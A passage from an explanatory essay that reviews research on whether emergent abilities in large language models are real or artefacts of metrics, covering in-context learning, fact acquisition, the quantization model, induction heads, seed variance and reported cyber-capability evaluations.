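Havlík objects that the 2022 definition describes graphs and ignores what happens inside the network. If researchers had only ever trained very large models, they would have no smaller ones to compare them with, so they could not call any of the abilities they saw emergent under that definition. The abilities would still have arisen somehow. He concludes that the debate over metrics misses the "ontological nature of emergence", which he attributes to nonlinearity, extreme sensitivity and cooperation among neurons.

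Nonlinearity makes it useful for a network to have many layers. If one layer doubled its input and the next tripled the result, a single layer that multiplied by six could replace both. Real networks put a nonlinear step between layers, such as turning every negative number into zero, so the layers can't be merged this way and the effect of one neuron depends on the activity of others. This helps explain how networks can learn complicated patterns. But untrained networks are also nonlinear, and so are small networks that cannot do addition. So although many abilities require nonlinearity, its presence is not evidence that a particular ability is emergent.

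His evidence for sensitivity is the experiment in which a tiny change to one starting weight affected a network as much as replacing all the weights. He compares this with the weather, where small differences grow until detailed forecasts fail. But this is a limit on prediction, so by itself it supports only the epistemological reading. It also doesn't show that the original and altered networks end up with different abilities. They could differ in nearly every parameter and still do addition equally well, just as two winters can have different weather from day to day but the same average temperature.

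Insensitivity to details would be better evidence for a higher level of organisation. Havlík cites the example that a model's loss depends strongly on its scale but only weakly on its shape, such as whether it has many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. Rajpal and Goodman found another example in their small network. They varied its fixed settings, such as how strongly the input drove the units, and measured how much information about those settings remained in what the trained layer encoded. This fell from about 22% of the information in the units' own activity before training to about 4% afterwards, so networks with different settings had come to encode the task in much the same way.

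That leaves cooperation among neurons, which spreads an ability such as recognising a cat across a network's weights. Havlík traces this idea to the physicist John Hopfield, who suggested in 1982 that memory could arise spontaneously from large numbers of simple neurons. He also points out that physicists had laws relating pressure, volume and temperature before anyone used the motion of molecules to explain them.

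Cooperation shows that abilities belong to whole networks, but this is only what Bedau calls nominal emergence, which is compatible with the mirage view. Havlík has a good case that researchers should study mechanisms, but these arguments give no reason to think any ability appears abruptly.

### Does an explanation make an ability less emergent?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) that most of the reported abilities are one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi give an example in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025). When a prompt contains 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, followed by 8 + 3, a large model continues with 12, because each answer in the examples is one too high.

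According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two. One of these tested knowledge of Hinduism, which requires memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".

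Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following instructions, can solve many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues attribute this to an implicit form of in-context learning. Bonial and colleagues, one of whom worked on the original study, report that the tasks these models solved without examples overlapped heavily with the tasks other models solved with examples.

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, a follow-up by Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), found a significant correlation between the scores of instruction-tuned models and those of the original models when the originals were given examples. The instruction-tuned models solved none of the tested tasks that the original models failed with examples. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since some tasks may be hard for both. The models were also small, with 7 or 13 billion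 parameters.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the original findings apply to newer models, which are much better at mathematics, science and programming. But newer models receive much more training after pre-training, so their success does not show what pre-training alone can produce.

Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the cause, explaining an ability does not show that it never emerged. Physicists can explain freezing by the forces between molecules, but freezing is still a real change. Whether the model itself changes suddenly depends on how in-context learning develops. Bonial and colleagues say it becomes more powerful with scale until it is strong enough for a particular task. If it grows gradually, performance on that task can jump without a separate sudden change in the model. If it appears abruptly, there is still a jump to explain, but in one underlying ability rather than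 in many tasks.

Wei and colleagues had also measured many of the abilities they studied with examples in the prompt, so in-context learning was part of what they called emergent. Lu and colleagues' result does suggest that the long list of emergent abilities overstates how many separate things a model has learned. This could strengthen the case for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it, because a single internal skill that works on many tasks is more likely to meet their condition of generalisation than dozens of unrelated tricks.

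Bigoulaeva and colleagues also infer that fears about models going far beyond their training data are overstated. However, users can supply examples as easily as researchers can, so they can still use a harmful ability that requires examples.

Havlík replies to Lu and colleagues that a prompt is not an outside cause of what a model does. Without an input, he argues, a trained network is only a store of numbers. He adds that nothing at the level of neurons marks parts of the input as examples, instructions or questions. He therefore attributes the behaviour to the model as a whole and calls it emergent whatever form the input takes.

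He is right that the examples alone do not produce the ability, since a model that is too small fails even with them. But Lu and colleagues did not need the missing labels to see what the examples contributed, because they could remove the examples and compare the results. His argument would also make everything a network does with an input emergent, including a small model's wrong sums, so the word would no longer distinguish one ability from another.

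### What would count as proof

Berti and colleagues turn the coarse-graining criterion into three questions about an ability. Does a simple internal mechanism track it? Does changing the mechanism change the behaviour? Can we predict the behaviour from the mechanism without the rest of the weights?

When adding 347 and 285, a model might store the 1 carried from the units column in a single internal variable. If researchers set that variable to 0, the answer should change from 632 to 622. If a few such variables also predicted the model's answers to new sums about as well as all of the model's internal activity did, its skill at addition would pass the test. If researchers instead found thousands of unrelated rules for particular pairs of numbers, the skill would fail the test, however accurately the model added.

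The intervention would support an ontological reading. Without it, an observer might have found only a summary that predicts a model well but plays no part in how it works, which would be a fact about the observer's description. Krakauer and colleagues accordingly say that the strongest evidence of emergence through compression comes from systems that operate directly on the coarse-grained variables. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence for a few abilities, but Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested.

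Even complete success would not settle the original dispute. The variable for the carry might form gradually as models grow, in which case addition would be emergent without a jump. Another ability might appear suddenly but depend on thousands of separate rules, so it would not count as emergent. To connect the two questions, researchers would have to look for the same mechanism in models of different sizes and check whether it appears at the size where the scores rise.

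This position therefore mostly replaces the question about jumps with one about mechanisms. Developers who want warning of a dangerous ability need to know when it will appear, but Krakauer and colleagues concede that they cannot tell in advance which tasks require a new internal organisation and which only require a larger model. Their approach could still help with forecasting if the mechanism behind an ability forms before test scores start to rise, because developers could then look for the mechanism in smaller models.

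## Whether some abilities are all-or-nothing in themselves: theorems, facts and multi-step tasks

According to the mirage view, strict metrics make gradual progress look sudden. But a strict metric seems appropriate for some tasks. The answer to a sum is right or wrong, and people often say that someone either knows a theorem or doesn't. If an ability is itself all-or-nothing, a score that jumps from 0 to 1 could measure it accurately.

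### Wanting the exact answer

Wei makes this argument with the sum 15 + 23. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the answer wants only 38. Wei accepts that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but thinks partial credit would not help test whether a model can add. He also thinks any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Researchers tend to improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so he wants benchmarks to reward the behaviour people care about.

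Researchers who consider emergence a mirage find partial credit just as natural. As Quanta Magazine points out, 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Koyejo and his colleagues therefore ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Mathematicians give partial credit too. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, had a gap, but mathematicians did not treat it as worthless, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it the following year.

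The right metric depends on what the answer is for. Someone checking a restaurant bill can make do with 376, but seven correct characters of an eight-character password are useless for logging in. So Wei is right about many tasks, but his argument is about which score matters to people. It doesn't show that the model changes suddenly when the score does.

A task with only right or wrong answers doesn't have to produce a jump in performance. Each answer to a sum is right or wrong, but a model's accuracy on a thousand sums can rise by 0.1 percentage points at a time. An ability is sharp only if accuracy rises over a narrow range of scale.

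### What it takes to know a theorem

The intermediate value theorem concerns continuous functions, which are roughly those whose graphs have no gaps. If such a function is negative at one point and positive at another, it is zero somewhere in between. A model might have learned this theorem in at least three senses.

A language model might be able to recite the intermediate value theorem. The theorem is false without the word "continuous", because a function can jump from −1 to 1 without ever being 0.

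The model might be able to recognise the correct theorem. A tester could show it two versions, one with the word "continuous" and one without, and ask which is true.

Or the model might be able to apply the intermediate value theorem, for example to prove that x³ + x − 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is continuous and equals −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so by the theorem it is zero somewhere in between. The question does not mention the theorem, so the model has to identify the theorem, work out the two values and check that the function is continuous.

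| | Score | Output | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Right or wrong, or marks for each condition | A definite sentence | The probability of each word, including "continuous" |
| Recognising | Right or wrong, or the probability of the true version | One of two choices | How strongly the model favours the true version |
| Applying | Valid or not, or marks for each step | A definite proof | The chance of getting each step right |

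The output is discrete in all three cases, because a model has to write some particular text. The score is discrete only if the tester gives no partial credit. The model's knowledge, as far as its probabilities reflect it, comes in degrees, although it could still change abruptly as models grow.

A smooth change in next-word probabilities can turn a failed proof into a successful one. Suppose a model's proof begins "Because the function is", and the model splits most of the probability for the next word between "continuous" and "increasing". Writing "increasing" makes the proof invalid, because an increasing function can jump over zero. If the rest of the proof is sound, the result depends on whether the model always writes the likelier word or picks at random according to the probabilities.

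| Probability of "continuous" | Valid proofs if the model always writes the likelier word | Valid proofs if it picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | None | 40% |
| 0.48 | None | 48% |
| 0.52 | All | 52% |
| 0.60 | All | 60% |

In the middle column, the model goes from certain failure to certain success when the probability rises by four percentage points. It would be odd to say the model learned the theorem at that moment. The halfway mark matters only because of the rule for choosing words, and under the other rule the success rate doesn't jump there.

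"Knowing a theorem" also covers several abilities that a model may acquire at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that a model could use facts to complete sentences well before it could use them to answer multiple-choice questions, although people usually find it easier to recognise a fact than to recite it. Whether the model seemed to "know" a fact would therefore depend on the test.

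### How models acquire single facts

If a model either has or lacks a fact, the probability of the right answer should jump when the model learns it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, a language model whose developers published its training text and partly trained versions. They wrote 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the text as they continued training the model.

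The model saw a third of the passages ten times in identical words, a third ten times in different words, and a third only once. The exposures were 100 training steps apart, and the model learned from about four million tokens at each step. The researchers then measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. These three kinds roughly correspond to reciting a fact, recognising it in other words and applying it.

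The probability of the right ending rose soon after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passages, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations. When the passages were reworded each time, the gains for copied sentences and paraphrases were almost equal. Repeating identical passages produced larger gains than rewording them, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level.

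The forgetting was regular. For a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on about 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last peak wiped out a roughly constant share of the original gain:

| Test sentences | Loss after identical passages | Loss after reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 25% | 21% |
| Paraphrased | 25% | 23% |
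| Combining several statements | 20% | 15% |

By extrapolation, the gain on copied sentences from identical passages would disappear after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues infer that if the gaps between a fact's appearances are longer than some such interval, the fact never builds up in the model, however long training lasts. They caution that the true interval probably differs from this estimate and varies with the type of fact.

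Small gains can add up to a sudden change in what the model writes. Suppose each exposure doubles the probability of the right answer, and the gains last. If the probability starts at 1%, it reaches 32% after five exposures and 64% after six. A model that always writes the most likely answer could still be wrong after five exposures but must be right after six. Chang and colleagues expect something like this, but they measured only probabilities, not what the model wrote.

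They also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger model should therefore need fewer exposures to a fact before it can state it. If a fact appears a fixed number of times in the training text, small models might never state it while large ones do, even though both improve only slightly with each exposure.

The start of fact learning looks different. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's birthplace and employer. The researchers tested the models on biographies with new wording, to distinguish knowing a fact from remembering a particular sentence about it. They also calculated the best score a model could get if it knew how common each answer was but nothing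 about any individual.

The models reached that score quickly, then plateaued for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. They began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after the plateau, and they learned this gradually. Strict scoring did not cause the plateau, because it appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy, which counted an answer only if every token was right. Zucchet and colleagues found that the parts of the network that look up facts by name formed during the plateau.

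In these two studies, the general skill of recalling facts about individuals had a distinct starting point, while knowledge of the facts themselves built up gradually. This suggests that the common view of a single fact as all-or-nothing and a general skill as a matter of degree is backwards. Chang and colleagues would have missed such a starting point, because their models had already read at least 168 billion tokens. Both studies mostly report averages over many facts, though, which could hide some facts that a model learned all at once.

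Another finding by Zucchet and colleagues supports the idea that the models acquired a general skill, a way of answering that they applied to everyone. As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it.

The plateau's length depended more on the data than on the model's size. For example, it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suggest that some emergent abilities may appear in larger models because developers train those models for longer.

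### One hurdle, or fifty in a row

In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises steadily as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when that height gets close to a metre.

How sharply her success rate rises depends on how much her jumps vary. If they have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, she clears the hurdle 2% of the time when her average jump is 90 centimetres and 98% of the time when it is 110. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the same increase in her average raises her success rate only from 31% to 69%. The share of hurdles she clears will also rise gradually if their heights vary widely, as the difficulty of questions does in some benchmarks.

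So far the analogy supports the mirage view, because it describes steady progress and a strict test. But Barak does not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can throw off everything after it. He compares this to tossing several coins and needing all of them to land heads. This is the same calculation as the mirage view's formula for exact match, p to the power k, but here the strictness comes from the task, since a proof with an invalid step is invalid whatever metric the tester chooses.

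The table gives a model's chances of completing a 50-step task if it cannot undo a mistake, and if it notices every failed step and can retry that step once.

| Errors per step | Success without retries | Success with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% | 88% |
| 1% | 61% | 99.5% |

A steady fall in the error rate turns a task the model almost always fails into one it usually completes. The retries have an even larger effect. A model that learned to notice its mistakes could go from 8% to 88% success without getting any better at the individual steps. A jump on a long task could therefore come from a new skill or from slow improvement in old ones, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

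Barak adds that people may not know how to break a real task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. In that case, researchers cannot give a model credit for each step. They may predict a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

The mirage view explains sudden scores by smooth progress underneath. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this around and explain smooth loss by sudden progress underneath. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be retrieving a fact or carrying out a procedure. They make three assumptions:

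1. A model has either learned a skill or not, and its performance depends on which skills it has learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for a skill follows a power law, so the skill ranked k in usefulness helps with a share of tokens p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

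In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and every skill saves the same amount of loss whenever a token calls for it. If a model has learned the first n skills, its loss above the floor comes from the skills it still lacks:

L_n − L∞ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N. The loss above the floor then falls as N^(−α), which is an ordinary scaling law, even though each skill appears abruptly.

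The curve looks smooth because nearly all the skills are rare. On Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083. At that value, the thousandth most useful skill would help with only about one token in 22,000. A model could learn that skill instantly and its average loss would hardly change, but its score on a benchmark that tested only that skill would jump.

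To check that the mechanism can work, they built an artificial task with 500 parts. A network received 100 random bits and a signal indicating which part to do. For each part, it had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The frequencies of the parts followed the power law, so some came up much more often than others. The networks learned the parts roughly in order of frequency. On each part, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth power law.

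The pattern was less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it dropped at several. If a model either had or lacked the skill for each token, its losses would be bimodal, but they weren't.

Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most tokens draw on several skills, just as many genes influence a person's height. They call tokens that depend on one skill monogenic and the others polygenic. The distinction also explains why performance jumps on some benchmark tasks and improves smoothly on others. It should jump if a task depends on a single skill, or on several that a model learns at about the same scale, and improve smoothly if the model learns the task's skills at many different scales.

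This makes the theory hard to test, because a token's loss curve can look equally smooth whether it depends on many small skills or on none. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of discrete skills was probably their riskiest, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

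Michaud and colleagues give retrieving a fact as an example of a skill that a language model either has or lacks, but Chang and colleagues found that the probability of a new fact rises a little with each exposure and then fades. "Learned" and "not learned" are at best convenient labels for the two ends of that process. Michaud and colleagues' model fits the general skill of recall better, because that skill did have a distinct start.

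### Whether later work supports the quantization model

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, repeated the basic result with 64 artificial tasks. The loss on each task fell suddenly at its own time during training, while the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. Networks tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier. When a task required two skills, its loss could fall in two steps, pausing at the level expected of a network that had learned only the first skill.

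Minniti and colleagues then trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and built a simplified model out of separate units that switch on or off. The simplified model chose the same next word as the transformer about 85% of the time. The units also formed in steps during training, although the researchers had not required this. These results are encouraging, but number names follow a short set of rules, so the task suits a theory of separate skills. The researchers say they have not tested their account on natural language or large language models, and that it remains unclear how well it fits complex skills that may develop gradually.

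They also cite research closer to ordinary language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. Liu and colleagues found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, which suggests that the order of learning depends on more than how often each skill is useful.

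*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts fairly well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative that keeps the idea of discrete skills but assumes they are learned one after another, like falling dominoes. Two other papers use the quantization model without testing its central assumption. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more flexible network design should improve faster with scale, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for models trained on a limited amount of text.

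A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether a model learns discrete skills, because theories without discrete skills predict the same curve. In one such theory, a network gradually builds a finer approximation of a smooth pattern in the data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines this theory with the quantization model and proposes that which one applies depends on whether the data form one connected structure or many separate clusters. The quantization model remains a plausible explanation of how sudden learning and smooth loss can coexist. The evidence for it is good in artificial tasks but still limited in large language models.

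### From no successes to nothing but successes

A recent test of hacking skills looks purely all-or-nothing. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the hardest simulated network the institute has built. Its designers gave it strong security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but two later OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run.

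According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

These counts score a failed run as zero, however far the model got. On an easier network, AISI also measured partial progress. It divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in only 3 of its 10 attempts, but it averaged 22 steps across all 10. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps each, progress that a count of completed runs would leave out.

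Graded tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also show a less extreme change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company, gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |

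The older model already had some of the relevant skills, and the newer one still failed most of the hard challenges, so the jump from no successes to only successes exaggerates the difference between them. The difference is still real, because the success rate at least doubled on every test in the table that either model could do at all. Progress also sped up on AISI's smoother measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models then exceeded its projections.

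The two generations may differ in training methods as well as size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It also has more than one possible explanation. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed at different points in different runs, it was probably too unreliable to complete a long series of steps. If it always stopped at the same obstacle, it probably lacked one skill that the later models had.

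## Whether anything changes abruptly inside the model

An abrupt change can mean that a model acquires a skill within a short stretch of training, or that it finishes training with a skill that a slightly smaller model never acquired. The 2022 claims about emergent abilities were based on comparing finished models of different sizes. Most research on what happens inside models follows one model through training, and an abrupt change during training doesn't have to produce a jump between sizes.

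### Abrupt in training, level across sizes

The best-known sudden change in training involves induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on each earlier token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. For example, if a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, the model becomes more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

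In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, models with more than one layer formed induction heads and became much better at using earlier text. A model typically gave the 500th token of a text at most 1.16 times as much probability as the 50th before the window, and about 1.5 times as much after it. These ratios are converted from differences in loss. The change also caused a bump in the overall training loss. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text, so the heads were at least partly responsible for it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar change in a small transformer, whose loss suddenly fell to almost zero as the heads formed.

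However, the 1.5-fold advantage was about the same in models of very different sizes. Small models form induction heads too, so these heads alone cannot explain why only the largest GPT-3 models could add three-digit numbers.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for four simple tasks in the Pythia models. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the models improved at the task. All but the weakest model, with 70 million parameters, ended up about equally good. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster.

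Performance can also jump between model sizes without any model changing suddenly during training. Suppose a task needs at least two layers, and a two-layer model learns it slowly over the whole of its training. A one-layer model never learns it, so the two sizes end up far apart on the task.

A sudden jump during training can also produce a jump between model sizes if larger models learn the skill from fewer tokens. Suppose a skill appears suddenly after 350 billion tokens in one model and after 250 billion in a model twice as large. If the developers stop training both at 300 billion, only the larger model has the skill. The smaller one would have learned it with 50 billion more tokens, so this jump between sizes depends on when the developers stopped.

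### Hundreds of runs of the same model

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. Another run of the same size would have a different seed, the number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to find out how much the seed matters.

They used two tasks. In one, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints about each digit's position, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the other, models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and then had to produce sequences of 60. They varied the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained each size with 200 random seeds for addition and 250 for counting.

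At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer problems well, others failing, and few falling in between. When Zhao and colleagues drew ordinary scaling curves for counting, with one run per size, some curves jumped and others rose almost in a straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. Two models of different sizes don't start with related weights even if they use the same seed, so each point on such a curve is a separate random sample of the results possible at that size.

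Steadily improving odds can look like a sudden jump. For example, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 80% over four model sizes.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step. Researchers who train one model of each size never see these averages, because each model scores either 5% or 90%. They have a 54% chance of seeing a single jump of 85 points and no drops, and the jump could come at any of the three steps. They also have a 39% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the model grows.

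The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score among those runs mostly rose gradually.

The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. They also appeared suddenly at two heads per layer when the researchers varied the number of heads instead. As soon as success was possible at all, the results split into two clusters, with no gradual improvement among the failing runs. Zhao and colleagues call the model size at which success becomes possible the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes. In counting, one-layer models failed on the longer sequences however wide they were, despite near-perfect accuracy at the lengths they had trained on.

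This partly supports both readings. As scale increases, the models themselves change abruptly at the minimum capacity, as the ontological reading requires. But a researcher who trained only one run per size would probably notice the ability only at a larger size, where success had become likely, and would mistake that size for the minimum. The position of the jump on their graph would therefore depend partly on how few runs they trained.

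Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each answer, they took the loss on the worst token, given the correct earlier tokens, and averaged these losses over the test. They used the worst token because errors are so rare that averaging over all the tokens would hide them. The clusters remained, and because this measure has no cut-off, a hard threshold can't be the cause. But one bad token still determines the result for the whole answer, so some of the distance between the clusters may come from looking only at the worst token.

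As the models got wider, their average accuracy across runs fell and then rose, a U-shaped pattern that Wei considered hard to explain by the choice of metric. But among runs that scored above 50%, accuracy rose steadily with width. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A U-shaped curve can therefore arise without the successful models getting any worse.

Zhao and colleagues write in their paper that "the discontinuities are real", but in a summary for the ICML conference they write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all". The first statement fits individual models, which either learn the skill or don't, and the second fits the odds of learning it, which rise gradually with model size.

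### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues therefore took trained Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, and reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on different mixes of news text and practice questions for MMLU, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mix.

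With 5% practice questions, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on MMLU. With 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 versions scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already scored in that range with 10%.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so those models were not answering with a letter. The clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the models had learned the multiple-choice format. This fits the evidence that much of the late rise on MMLU comes from learning the format, and it also shows that at some sizes, whether a model learns it depends on chance.

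The loss on MMLU also fell into clusters. In a statistical test on the models trained with 10% practice questions, clustering this strong would arise less than once in 1,000 times if the losses came from a distribution with a single peak. The loss on ordinary text did have a single peak, so the failed runs were not simply worse models. With 5% practice questions, the loss on MMLU even separated groups of models whose accuracies were all near zero. Loss is a continuous metric, so on the mirage view it should have smoothed out the clusters.

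This experiment tests how models relearn a skill, because most of each network kept what it had learned in its original training. It also compares only two model sizes. It is good evidence that chance can split language models into clusters, but weaker evidence about how the skill first appears.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first one will begin with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. In this case the larger models split, with most six-layer models scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

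Average accuracy can also change abruptly. It jumped from near 0% to 80% when the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule to 10%, although this was a change in the data rather than in the size of the model.

### What happens when a skill appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when individual language models learn a skill, and for its cause. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Pythia's developers had saved copies of every model throughout training, mostly every 1,000 steps.

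In the main test, a model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

According to a blog post about the research, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), one 410-million-parameter model gave the right number a probability near zero for most of its training. The probability then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. A probability has no pass/fail threshold, so the scoring rule did not create this jump.

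To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the versions of the model saved just before and just after the jump. They replaced one attention head's pattern in the earlier version with that head's pattern from the later version, measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and repeated this for each head. In the copying task, one of the most important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy. Replacing only these two patterns closed most of the performance gap between the two versions.

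They found similar jumps when models completed a word that had appeared earlier, continued a numbered list and supplied "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary. Replacing more patterns, up to 16, raised the probability further. Because the researchers intervened on the model, this is evidence that the attention patterns caused the jump and didn't just coincide with it. It also suggests that the rest of the network could already support the right answer before the jump, since the earlier copy gave that answer with only its attention patterns replaced.

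It is less certain how abrupt the change was. Saved copies 1,000 steps apart are separated by about 2.1 billion tokens, so a rise spread over two billion tokens would look instantaneous, though that is only 0.7% of the training run. Each test also used a single prompt, because the jump came at different times for different prompts within the same task. A benchmark that averages hundreds of prompts could therefore show a gradual rise even if the model learned each answer suddenly.

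The ten runs of each size also had similar training loss, although only some had learned to copy. This complicates the claim by Du and colleagues that abilities appear at a threshold in the loss, because at these small sizes the loss does not determine which runs can copy.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they have more attention heads, each of which might find the right pattern. The blog post compares heads to lottery tickets. If each head independently had a 2% chance, a model with 11 heads would have a 20% chance of learning the skill, and one with 80 heads would have an 80% chance. Smoothly rising odds would then produce sudden successes in individual models, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

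Experiments on artificial tasks give this idea some support. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of the 16 input bits. A small transformer learned the outputs one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss. Adding attention heads improved learning. When the researchers steered the heads towards the right bits from the start, the flat stretches in the loss disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately.

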